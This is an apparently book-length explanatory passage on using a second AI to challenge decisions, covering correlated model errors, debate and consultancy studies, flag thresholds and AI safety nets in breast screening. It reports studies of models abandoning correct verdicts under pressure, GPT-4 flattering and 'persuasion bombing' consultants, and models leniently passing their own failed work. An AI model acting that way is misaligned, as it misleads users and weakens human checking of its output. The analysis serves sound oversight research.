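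Varying one input at a time can miss dangerous combinations. If the loan had a variable interest rate, a 6 per cent fall in cash flow or a 6 per cent rise in debt payments would each leave the company above the limit, but both together would bring the ratio down to 1.24. The challenger should therefore also test combinations of inputs that tend to worsen together, such as sales and interest rates in a downturn.

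The bank's rule is simple enough for software to find the exact limits. When a model makes the recommendation, the challenger has to rerun that model with each changed input, because a language model's guess about what would change the recommendation may be wrong. Rerunning the model shows where its recommendation changes, but the right decision may change elsewhere. A challenger built on the same model may also share its errors.

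The procedure also can't test an input that nobody listed. If a regulator is about to close the company's main factory and the application omits permits, the challenger could vary every figure in the table without finding the problem.

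## Keeping the challenger independent of the recommender

The simplest way to build a challenger is to prompt one model twice, first to recommend a decision and then to look for reasons the decision may be wrong. The challenge may not be independent, because the second prompt changes the model's task but not what it learned in training. In the case of the man with chest pain, a model that overlooks how early the nurse drew the blood when it recommends discharge may well overlook it again when it criticises the discharge. Requiring the model always to object doesn't help much, because it can object on other grounds, such as the patient's age, and still miss the mistake.

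### What shared errors cost

Two AI systems tend to be wrong on the same cases, as do a person and an AI. Suppose a recommender errs on 100 of 1,000 cases. The challenger would have made some of the same errors, so it does not object to those. It catches 70 per cent of the others.

Errors caught = recommender's errors × (1 − shared fraction) × catch rate

If the challenger shares half of the errors, it catches 100 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 35, and the other 65 get through.

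| Fraction of errors shared | Caught at a 70% catch rate | Caught at a 90% catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 90 |
| A quarter | 52.5 | 67.5 |
| Half | 35 | 45 |
| Three quarters | 17.5 | 22.5 |

Starting from 35 errors caught, the hospital would gain more by cutting the overlap from half to a quarter than by raising the catch rate from 70 to 90 per cent. It could also easily overestimate the challenger by testing it on junior doctors' mistakes. It might measure a catch rate of 70 per cent and expect the challenger to catch 70 of the recommender's errors instead of 35.

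### How many opinions a panel contains

One response is to add more models. A formula from survey statistics estimates how much this helps:

Effective number of judges = *N* ÷ [1 + (*N* − 1)*r*]

*N* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges count as nine if *r* is 0, but as one if *r* is 1, because they then always err together.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT, Claude and Gemini. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise the figure above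 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0 per cent of the items, and the best single model on 71.8 per cent. On two other sets of items, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time.

The formula assumes that every pair of judges has the same correlation and that every vote counts equally. Correlations between Kohli's pairs ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, but a second method that allows for unequal correlations gave almost the same answer. The assumption matters more for a lopsided panel. Eight copies of one model and a ninth, independent model would count as 1.2 judges, although they provide two separate opinions, because the copies outvote the ninth model. An organisation can avoid this by considering a challenger's objection separately instead of adding it to a vote. The formula also ignores accuracy, so a challenger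 that answered at random would count as independent even though it would be useless.

For a recommender and one challenger, it is more useful to know how often both are wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate this from the two error rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation:

Chance that both are wrong = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

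If two models each err on 10 per cent of cases and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1 per cent of cases, so the challenger shares 10 of every 100 errors the recommender makes. When Kohli's nine models chose the better of two chatbot answers, the correlation between their errors was 0.44. With that correlation and the same error rate, both models would be wrong on 5 per cent of cases, and the challenger would share half of the recommender's errors. The worked example is therefore not especially pessimistic.

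### How often models make the same mistake

If a decision has more than two options, the recommender and the challenger can both be wrong but choose different options, so the challenger would still object. In practice, models often choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covers over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Guesses among the three wrong options would match 33 per cent of the time.

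Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for which company built them. Better models make fewer mistakes, but a second good model may catch a smaller share of those that remain.

The pattern also appears in professional questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the majority vote did not always select it.

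Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, tested seven AI systems on 32 real patient cases, most of them involving bones and X-rays. All seven failed the same 11 cases. If they had failed independently at their measured rates, all seven would have failed together on only about six. On one hip X-ray, every system missed the same second fracture. Doctors chose cases they thought likely to mislead AI, and no system passed more than eight, so such failures occur less often in ordinary work than these results suggest. But the results show that a hospital can consult AI systems from several vendors about a difficult case and get the same wrong answer from most of them.

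### Models that favour their own work

A model that checks its own recommendation may also be too lenient. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models judge whether work met objective criteria, such as whether a program passed a given test. They compared how often each model wrongly passed its own failed work with how often it wrongly passed failed work from unrelated models.

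On programming problems, most models were more lenient towards their own work. The ratio was about 1.7 for two Claude models and 20 for GPT-5, but GPT-5 judged 97 per cent of the criteria correctly overall, so its ratio may reflect only a few mistakes. On simple writing instructions, such as avoiding commas, the bias was usually too small to be statistically significant. On medical questions, some models judged their own answers more harshly than other models' answers. Where the bias existed, it often extended to models from the same family. A vote among models from five families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

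### Giving way and arguing back

A challenger may find a real mistake and then drop its objection when a senior doctor disagrees. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong.

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a paper from Meta, tested nine models on tasks such as deciding whether a text was toxic. Asking again or trivially changing the prompt altered only 2 to 9 per cent of their verdicts. The researchers then challenged the models for up to ten rounds, with tactics ranging from mild doubt to a made-up claim that three reviewers disagreed. The models changed 25 to 71 per cent of their verdicts under these scripted challenges, and 62 to 91 per cent when another model adapted its arguments to the conversation.

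Between 56 and 63 per cent of the verdict changes under scripted pressure moved away from the right answer, as did 70 per cent of those under adaptive pressure. A judge that was right on 60 per cent of items and changed its verdicts at random would move away from the right answer 60 per cent of the time, so the models may not have been reconsidering the evidence. The researchers chose borderline items, which made the models look less stable. On an ordinary sample from one of the datasets, the rates under scripted pressure were 5 to 13 points lower, but the rate under adaptive pressure was about the same.

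Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, found similar behaviour in medical diagnosis. Nine models diagnosed 1,391 written cases, and a simulated patient then insisted on a wrong diagnosis without adding any symptoms. On average, the models adopted the patient's diagnosis in 23 per cent of conversations and switched to a different one in another 20 per cent. Newer commercial models resisted better but not completely. When the patient proposed a plausible wrong diagnosis, GPT-5.6 Luna adopted it in only 16 per cent of conversations but changed its leading diagnosis in 42 per cent. Simulated patients who only expressed doubt changed diagnoses more often than most of those who named a condition.

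A recommender can also defend a wrong answer harder when someone questions it. Randazzo and colleagues found this in *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, which Walsh summarises for MIT Sloan in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*. The researchers examined 4,339 prompts from 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants, who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. When consultants questioned its analysis, GPT-4 first added more statistics supporting the same conclusion. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to try harder, but kept its recommendation. When they questioned it further, it used a wider mix of claims about its credibility, logical arguments and friendly language. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives the number of consultants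 as 244, possibly because the two accounts count different groups.

The difference may come from the tasks. The models in *Jagged Judges* had to restate a short verdict, while the consultants asked GPT-4 to justify a long analysis. But GPT-4 is also much older than most of the other models, so this is only a guess. Either way, an organisation shouldn't treat whether a recommender holds firm or gives in as evidence of which side is right. The physician can settle the dispute over the blood test by looking up when the nurse drew the blood.

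Randazzo and colleagues suggest checking the AI's work outside the chat and having separate AI judges criticise that work. Checking outside the chat gives the AI no opportunity to persuade the person checking. Separate judges help only to the extent that they don't share the recommender's errors.

### Debate and consultancy

In AI debate, two copies of the same model are assigned to argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model judges between them. If one of the answers is right, one copy will argue for it, even when both would have chosen the other answer on their own. The method works only if true arguments tend to persuade the judge more than false ones.

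Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for a single answer and a judge decides whether to accept it. In the standard version, the experimenter picks the answer at random, so the model argues for the wrong one half the time. In open consultancy, the model argues for the answer it rates best, which is closer to how a recommender works.

Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) found in early studies that debate beat standard consultancy, but standard consultancy is easy to beat because a judge who always trusts the consultant is right only half the time. A judge who always trusts an open consultant does as well as the model itself, and Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate did not reliably beat open consultancy.

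*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Modulo Research and presented at AAAI, used open consultancy with human judges. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people answered hard questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language, while chatting with an early version of ChatGPT's model. They scored 69 per cent. Those who also read one argument for each answer scored 73 per cent, and the model alone scored 75 per cent. This was a weak test of debate because neither side could reply to the other.

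The main experiment tested something closer to one model with two prompts. In it, 106 freelancers received GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. GPT-4 had answered 75 per cent of the questions correctly. Half of the freelancers also received follow-up questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answers. They scored 73 per cent and the others scored 74 per cent, not a significant difference. Where GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts thought that only 39 per cent of its follow-up questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

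Both groups also became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after their research. Several people explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. They had started from its answer and looked for problems with it, which is how many organisations would use a challenger.

The researchers also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people working with a model had beaten both people and the model working separately. On factual questions, people who answered correctly had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. This suggests that people may have succeeded by answering what they knew and trusting the model on the rest, rather than by cross-examining it, though harder questions may simply have led to longer conversations. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any such method had beaten open consultancy with human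 judges and a leading model as the consultant.

### A panel with a challenger on it

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft system in which one model plays five doctors. Dr Hypothesis ranks the possible diagnoses and Dr Test-Chooser selects tests. Dr Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could disprove it. Dr Stewardship objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and Dr Checklist looks for inconsistencies. The panel then agrees on whether to ask a question, order a test or give a diagnosis.

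The researchers tested the system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, revealing each patient's details only on request. The panel, using OpenAI's o3 model, got 79.9 per cent of diagnoses right and spent an average of $2,397 per patient. Without the panel, o3 got 78.6 per cent right and spent $7,850. That version of the panel therefore saved a lot of money but hardly improved accuracy. A more expensive version got 85.5 per cent right and spent $7,184.

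These results do not show what Dr Challenger contributed. Comparing the panel with plain o3 tests all five roles together, and the versions of the panel differ in how they trade cost against accuracy. Researchers would have to run the same panel on the same cases with and without the challenger to isolate its effect. Dr Stewardship seems a more likely source of the savings, while the challenger might help most by keeping the panel from settling on a diagnosis too soon.

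### Making the challenger more independent

There is only weak evidence that using a challenger from a different model family makes it more independent of the recommender. In Kohli's experiment, the correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same family and 0.39 between models from different ones. In each of the three most similar pairs, the two models came from different companies.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false claims, inferring each verdict from the model's internal activity instead of its written answer. With one method, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and with another method it rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

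A small loss of ability can cancel the benefit of a challenger whose errors are less correlated with the recommender's. If both models err on 10 per cent of cases, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the number of errors they share from 42 to 33 in every 100 recommender errors. A challenger that catches 70 per cent of the errors it doesn't share would then catch 47 instead of 40. If the new challenger caught only 60 per cent of them, it would catch 40, the same as before. An organisation should therefore choose the model that catches the most real errors by its recommender on past cases, whoever built it. When two candidates do equally well, leniency towards related models is a better reason than error correlation to prefer one from another family.

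Giving the challenger different information should help more, since a challenger that reads only the recommender's summary can't find a fact the summary leaves out. The hospital could give it the nurse's original entries, and the bank could give it the signed contracts. There is little direct evidence for this. The blog post *9 Judges, 2 Votes* (2026) describes an experiment in which Yang Shu added an outside check, such as running software tests, to a panel of AI judges. Accuracy rose by 10 to 23 points where the panel was split, but not at all where it agreed. That is discouraging because models that share an error agree on it, though the result may depend on how Shu combined the checks with the votes.

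A fresh context is a new session without the conversation that produced the recommendation. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, documents and scripts and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. Each review's score combined the share of errors found with the share of objections that were right. A fresh session scored 28.6 per cent, significantly better than the 21.7 per cent for a second review in the original session. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1 per cent, which was not significantly worse than the fresh session. Song had first reported that the fresh session was clearly better than the single review too, but withdrew the claim after finding that the records of one run could not be verified. In a fresh session, the model found 27 per cent of the planted errors, and about two-thirds of its objections did not match any of them.

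A challenger may also catch more errors if the organisation presents the work as someone else's. Song cites research by Tsui (2026) on 14 open models, which often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected the same errors when the text appeared to come from someone else. This blind spot averaged 64.5 per cent. The tests did not include models that reason at length before answering, so the blind spot may be smaller in current systems.

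The evidence is stronger for hiding the first answer. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models difficult problems in mathematics, science and programming, sometimes with a wrong solution in the prompt. Including the wrong solution typically cut accuracy by 10 to 20 per cent, and performance still dropped substantially when the prompt said the solution was wrong. On number puzzles, the models' new attempts resembled the wrong solution more closely than attempts made without it. The strongest models' accuracy fell less. GPT-5's fell from 87.5 to 81.7 per cent on one set of mathematics problems and barely changed on another. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, GPT-4's diagnoses similarly moved towards the doctor's when it could see them.

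A challenger has to see a proposal to criticise it, but the organisation can first have it judge the case from the original records in a new session and save that answer. The challenger then sees the recommendation and writes an objection if the two answers differ. The saved answer also protects against sycophancy, because staff can see whether the challenger later changed its answer and ask which new fact justified the change. None of these experiments tested the whole procedure, but it requires little more than a second prompt.

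## Which cases to challenge

An organisation with an independent challenger has to set a threshold, which is the estimated chance of a mistake above which the challenger objects. A lower threshold catches more errors but also produces more false challenges. People need time to review each objection properly, and they become less patient as the number of objections grows.

### A loose and a strict setting

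Suppose an organisation makes 10,000 decisions a year and 300 of them are wrong. On a loose setting, its challenger flags 70 per cent of the wrong decisions and 5 per cent of the correct ones. On a strict setting, it flags 50 per cent and 1 per cent. The result also depends on uptake, the share of challenges people act on. Here, they act on 60 per cent of correct flags and 5 per cent of false ones.

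| | Loose setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions flagged | 210 | 150 |
| Correct decisions flagged | 485 | 97 |
| Total flags | 695 | 247 |
| Share of flags that are right | 30% | 61% |
| Errors that people correct | 126 | 90 |
| Correct decisions that people spoil | 24 | 5 |
| Net gain | 102 | 85 |

The organisation makes 32 correct decisions for every wrong one, so even at a false-challenge rate of 5 per cent, false challenges outnumber correct ones by more than two to one.

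The loose setting yields about 17 more corrections but raises 448 more flags, or 27 for each extra correction. If each flag takes ten minutes to review, each extra correction takes four and a half hours of work, which is little for a decision about a heart attack but a lot for one about an expenses claim.

The table also assumes that people respond to both settings in the same way, which is doubtful. Staff have more reason to read a flag carefully when six in ten have been right than when three in ten have. The strict setting would do better than the loose one if uptake of right flags rose above about 71 per cent under the strict setting, or if it fell below 52 per cent under the loose one.

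### Rare errors and alert fatigue

The share of decisions that are wrong (the base rate) matters as much as the quality of the challenger. In the next table, only the number of errors changes, while the two settings and the uptake figures stay the same.

| Wrong decisions per 10,000 | Loose: share of flags that are right | Loose: net gain | Strict: share of flags that are right | Strict: net gain |
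|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 61% | 398 | 85% | 296 |
| 300 | 30% | 102 | 61% | 85 |
| 100 | 12% | 17 | 34% | 25 |
| 20 | 3% | −17 | 9% | 1 |

The strict setting is better when fewer than about 164 decisions in 10,000 are wrong. With only 20 errors in 10,000, the loose setting does harm, because people introduce more errors than they fix. An organisation that replaces its recommender with a more accurate one should therefore review its challenger's threshold. The new recommender makes fewer errors for the challenger to find, but the number of false challenges hardly changes.

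These figures leave out alert fatigue, the tendency to dismiss correct warnings after seeing many false ones. According to *A Randomized Controlled Trial of CITE (Clinical Inference Tethered to Evidence)*, a registered UCSF trial, an earlier trial used generic rules that raised roughly 30 or more flags per patient encounter, and it had null results. At 20 seconds a flag, 30 flags would take a clinician ten minutes per encounter.

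CITE, a new system, checks AI-written care plans for specific hazards, such as a drug that conflicts with the patient's allergies or laboratory results, and quotes the evidence for each flag. The researchers plan to randomly assign 240 primary care patients to ordinary care, an AI care plan with basic safeguards, or an AI care plan with both basic safeguards and CITE. The main outcomes include CITE's accuracy, the number of flags per encounter, and the share of flags that clinicians accept. Serious hazards are too rare for a trial of this size to show whether CITE reduces them.

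Fatigue may not have caused the earlier null result, since generic flags may have been useless even in small numbers. CITE changes both the number of flags and their content, so the new trial won't separate their effects.

### Working out a threshold

An organisation can calculate when a flag is worth raising if it is willing to put rough values on the consequences:

*p* × *u* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *v* × *C* + *T*

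Here *p* is the chance that the decision is wrong, and *u* and *v* are the shares of correct and false flags that people act on. *B* is the benefit of correcting an error, *C* is the harm of overturning a correct decision, and *T* is the burden of reviewing the flag.

An office that processes routine insurance claims might gain as much from correcting an error as it loses from spoiling a correct decision, and reviewing a flag might cost a twentieth of that amount. Given the example's uptake figures, a flag is then worth raising when the chance of an error exceeds 15 per cent. Only 13 per cent of the extra flags under the loose setting are right, so on average they aren't worth raising.

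For chest pain, suppose that sending home a patient with a heart attack is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary blood test, and that having to review a flag is half as bad as the test. The threshold then falls to about 0.9 per cent. The man whose nurse drew his blood too early had a 4.5 per cent risk based on that test, so the challenger should object to his discharge.

The formula treats each flag separately, but each flag leaves less attention for the others. A simple correction is to start with the number of flags that staff can review properly, then find the threshold that produces that number. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of different ways to use AI, lists a simulation that took a similar approach. It set the AI's threshold so that one radiologist and the AI would send as many scans for joint discussion as two radiologists do.

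### A safety net in German breast screening

Breast screening is a hard test for a challenger because errors are rare. It is also the best-documented case of a safety net in real use. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. In the German programme, two radiologists independently read each mammogram, or breast X-ray. If either finds it suspicious, they hold a consensus conference with a senior colleague to decide whether to recall the woman for more tests.

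The AI came from a German company, Vara, and sorted the scans into three groups:

- **Clearly normal, about 60 per cent of scans.** The software tagged these as normal in the radiologist's worklist.
- **Highly suspicious, about 1.5 per cent.** The software showed nothing at first. If the radiologist passed the scan as normal, an alert appeared and highlighted the suspicious area, and the radiologist had to accept or reject it.
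- **Everything else.** The radiologist got no opinion from the AI.

The AI uses the tag to recommend a decision before the radiologist judges the case, and the alert to challenge the radiologist's decision afterwards. It took none of the radiologists' attention in the middle group of cases, where it was least sure.

At least one radiologist used the software for 260,739 of the women. The AI rated 3,959 of their scans highly suspicious, but the radiologist had often reached the same conclusion already, so the alert appeared for only 2,233 scans, or one for every 117 women. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. About 38 per cent of the women recalled after an accepted alert had cancer, compared with 15 per cent of all women recalled in the study.

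Radiologists accepted 43 per cent of the 2,029 alerts that did not lead to a cancer diagnosis, far above the 5 per cent in the worked example. This did less harm than it might have because accepting an alert only sent the scan to a conference, and 17 per cent of the 2,029 ended in a recall. An organisation can use a looser threshold if someone checks the accepted alerts before anything happens to the patient.

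After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, a rise of 17.6 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with the AI and 38.3 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

PRAIM was not randomised, and its results depend heavily on the adjustment. Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI software. Some used it to get through the scans tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the harder ones, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group. The researchers had to change their analysis plan to correct for this. Before the correction, the detection rate was 6.4 per 1,000 with the AI and 6.0 without it, and the recall rate was 44.5 with the AI and 38.4 without it. Eisemann and colleagues disclose that Vara funded the study, helped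 to design it and write it up, and employed three of its authors.

The 204 cancers found after an alert amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women. This count does not depend on the adjustment, and it is close to the adjusted gain of 1.0 per 1,000, which makes a real benefit more believable. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would have missed all 204 without the alerts. This is probably too strong, because a second radiologist read every scan and might have found some of them.

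It is also unclear how much the extra cancers mattered. Much of the increase was in ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never become dangerous. Its detection rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, while the rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2, was not statistically significant. No one will know how many of the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected were right until follow-up shows which of those women developed cancer.

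### What a looser net costs

Three later studies sent a larger share of scans for another look. In Aberdeen, de Vries, Lip and colleagues had the AI check scans after the normal double reading (*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, 2026). It flagged 1,345 (about 12 per cent) of the 10,889 women whom the radiologists had not planned to recall or had already assessed as part of routine screening. Reviewers recalled 55 of them, and 11 had cancer.

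Reviewers dealt with 63 per cent of the flags in under 30 seconds and about 90 per cent within a minute. This speed may reflect sound judgement or alert fatigue, and it is too early to tell which, because the three-year follow-up is not yet available. When reviewers decided against a recall, their reason in 54 per cent of cases was that the breast looked much the same on earlier mammograms. A challenger that compared old and new scans might avoid many such flags, although Vara's AI did use earlier scans when it had them.

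De Vries and colleagues also simulated a stricter threshold, which would have missed one of the 11 cancers and reduced the extra reading work from 6 to 4 per cent. That could be a reasonable trade for a service short of radiologists if it used the time saved to find cancers elsewhere.

In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) used a more labor-intensive approach with 15,356 women in Germany. Every scan with the AI's top risk score went straight to the consensus conference, where three people had to discuss it. This added 861 scans to the 1,403 that radiologists had referred, and 149 recalls to the existing 689. It found ten more cancers, of which nine were invasive and all of a comparatively low-risk type. The AI missed four aggressive triple-negative cancers.

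In those results, when the AI gave a scan its top score only because of calcium deposits, and scored the deposits below 75 out of 100, the woman never turned out to have cancer. A challenger could therefore make fewer unnecessary challenges by using a different threshold for each kind of finding. The researchers noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, so someone needs to test it on new patients.

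American clinics usually have one radiologist read each scan, so a safety net has more missed cancers to catch. *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow* (Louis, Wakelin and colleagues, 2026) examines a system used at 109 American sites. The AI first marked suspicious areas for the radiologist. If the radiologist still decided against a recall and the AI's score was above a threshold, a breast imaging specialist reviewed the scan. The radiologist heard about this review only if the specialist agreed with the AI, and then made the final decision.

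Having a specialist review the AI's objections first spares the radiologist most of the false challenges, and those that remain have a respected colleague's support. The specialist resembles the tiebreaker in a hybrid confirmation tree but knows that the AI has objected and does not make the final decision. The specialists reviewed 8 per cent of the 208,891 scans. The detection rate was 5.6 cancers per 1,000, compared with 4.6 before the system was introduced, and the recall rate was 11.1 per cent, compared with 10.6.

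The study is a before-and-after comparison, so it can't rule out the effects of other changes over the same period. Most of its authors worked for or held shares in DeepHealth, which makes the AI. Louis and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not separate the specialists' contribution from that of the AI's marks.

| Study | Who had passed the scan before the flag | Flags as a share of scans | Flags per cancer found |
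|---|---|---|---|
| Eisemann and colleagues | One radiologist | 0.9% | 11 |
| Lehnen and colleagues | Two radiologists | 5.6% | 86 |
| Louis and colleagues | One radiologist, with the AI's marks | 8.0% | Unknown |
| de Vries and colleagues | Two radiologists and any conference | 12.4% | 122 |

Part of the difference comes from timing. Fewer missed cancers remain after two radiologists have passed a set of scans, so a larger share of the AI's flags will be wrong, even if the AI is just as good. An organisation that already has two people judge every case needs a stricter threshold for flagging than one that relies on a single person.

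### Giving some cases less attention

A hospital can also find time for flags by spending less time on cases that are almost certainly fine. Sweden's randomized MASAI trial tested this. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results for about 105,900 women. Half had standard double reading. For the other half, the AI scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also helped radiologists find suspicious areas.

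The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next screening is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the AI and 1.76 without it. This is the 12 per cent fall in AusDoc's headline, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.41), and the true effect could be anything from a 35 per cent fall to an 18 per cent rise. The trial was designed to show that the AI was not much worse than double reading, and it succeeded. Screening picked up 80.5 per cent of cancers with the AI and 73.8 per cent without it, and correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women in both groups.

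*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, adds that the AI reduced the number of readings by 44 per cent and raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women. Although radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000, only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared before the next screening. Even at the favourable end of the confidence interval, the fall would be 0.6 per 1,000. So most of the extra cancers would not have come to light in the next two years. Finding some of them early may have saved lives, but others may never have caused harm.

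MASAI is the best evidence that a service can safely move attention from low-risk cases to high-risk ones. It is weaker evidence about challenges, because the AI advised radiologists while they read the scans, rather than objecting afterwards.

A Spanish trial went further and tested leaving low-risk scans unread. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes how Elías-Cabot and colleagues put the scans of 31,301 women in Córdoba through two procedures. In one, two radiologists read every scan without AI. In the other, the AI cleared 19,917 low-risk scans by itself, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. Every woman still had the standard reading, so the researchers could see what the AI procedure missed.

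The AI's procedure found 228 cancers and the standard one found 198. Eleven of the cancers that only the standard procedure found were in scans the AI had cleared. Nine of those eleven were in tomosynthesis scans, which combine several X-rays into a three-dimensional picture.

The AI's procedure also raised the recall rate from 4.8 to 5.5 per cent. OncoDaily reports that this failed the trial's standard for being no worse than double reading. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that it met the standard, but OncoDaily must be right, because the standard allowed a relative increase of 5 per cent and the actual increase was almost 15 per cent. The whole increase came from ordinary mammograms. With tomosynthesis, recall and detection both stayed about the same, and radiologists had 65.5 per cent less to read.

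In these studies, radiologists found far more cancers per hour when reviewing safety-net alerts than when reading low-risk scans twice. Reading the 19,917 low-risk scans twice took 39,834 readings and found 11 cancers that the AI's procedure missed. De Vries and colleagues put an average reading at 59 seconds, so finding each of those cancers took about 59 hours of reading. In PRAIM, radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on scans in the safety-net group. At that rate, the 2,233 alerts took about 61 hours, or 18 minutes for each of the 204 cancers. This estimate leaves out the time spent in conferences, and some of the 204 cancers may have been found without the alerts, but neither correction could account for such a large difference.

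Some patients will not accept a hospital leaving scans unread, and the law may not allow it. The hospital would also have to set the right threshold for which scans to leave unread. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, an early feasibility study, found that leaving only the lowest-scoring scans unread would have cut the work by 17 per cent and missed 1 per cent of the cancers. A higher threshold would have cut the work by 47 per cent and missed 7 per cent of the cancers.

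Keeping a human reader for the low-risk cases may protect patients less than it appears to. PRAIM radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans tagged as normal and 30 seconds on scans without a tag or an alert. Among the scans that the AI considered normal, they found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 0.23 in the comparison group. The lower rate in the AI group is consistent with automation bias, but radiologists who noticed something odd in a scan tagged as normal may also have switched to their usual software, which would have moved any cancer in that scan into the comparison group.

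### Rechecking the threshold

A threshold that works today may not work after a change in equipment or patients. Before the Aberdeen study began, the mammography machines had a software update. The AI then recommended recalling 14.6 per cent of women, up from 13.0 per cent in an earlier test at the same site. De Vries and colleagues thought the update might have caused the increase, though it could also have been natural variation. The AI's maker had advised resetting the threshold, but there was no time. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google ran its mammography AI in the background at 12 British sites, the live scans differed enough from earlier ones that the threshold needed resetting.

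Small changes in a challenger's behaviour matter when errors are rare. If the strict challenger in the 10,000-decision example began to flag 2 per cent of correct decisions instead of 1 per cent, the share of its flags that are right would fall from 61 to 44 per cent. Staff would notice more false challenges without knowing why. The organisation could easily detect the change by counting flags every week, without checking which were right, because the total would rise from 247 to 344 a year.

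### Systems that learn when to show advice

A threshold applies the same rule to everyone, although people differ in what they know and how they use advice. Zana Buçinca, who led the carbohydrate experiment on cognitive forcing, has since worked on software that adapts to the person. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, used reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns from rewards which action works best in each situation. They built the system in three steps:

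1. They had 142 people choose exercise programmes for fictitious patients. For each decision, the software picked a form of help at random: nothing, a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, or help on request.
2. From these records, an algorithm estimated how well each form of help worked in each situation, counting its effect on later decisions as well as the current one. A situation combined such things as the AI's certainty, the person's knowledge and how much the person enjoyed thinking hard.
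3. New participants received whichever form of help had the highest estimate for their situation.

In two experiments, with 316 and 964 people, those who used the version that aimed for accuracy made significantly better decisions than those who had any other kind of support. One comparison group in the larger experiment got a random form of help each time, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024). People using the adaptive system did better than this group too, so the benefit came from matching the help to the situation and not just from variety. Harvard's engineering school (SEAS) reports that people using the system often did better than either people or the AI alone.

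A version that aimed to teach people the task beat the accuracy version only in the first experiment, and only among people who did not enjoy thinking hard. Those people also seldom asked for help when it was optional, while people who enjoyed thinking hard asked more than twice as often. If a hospital offers a challenge only on request, the people who most need one may therefore seldom get one.

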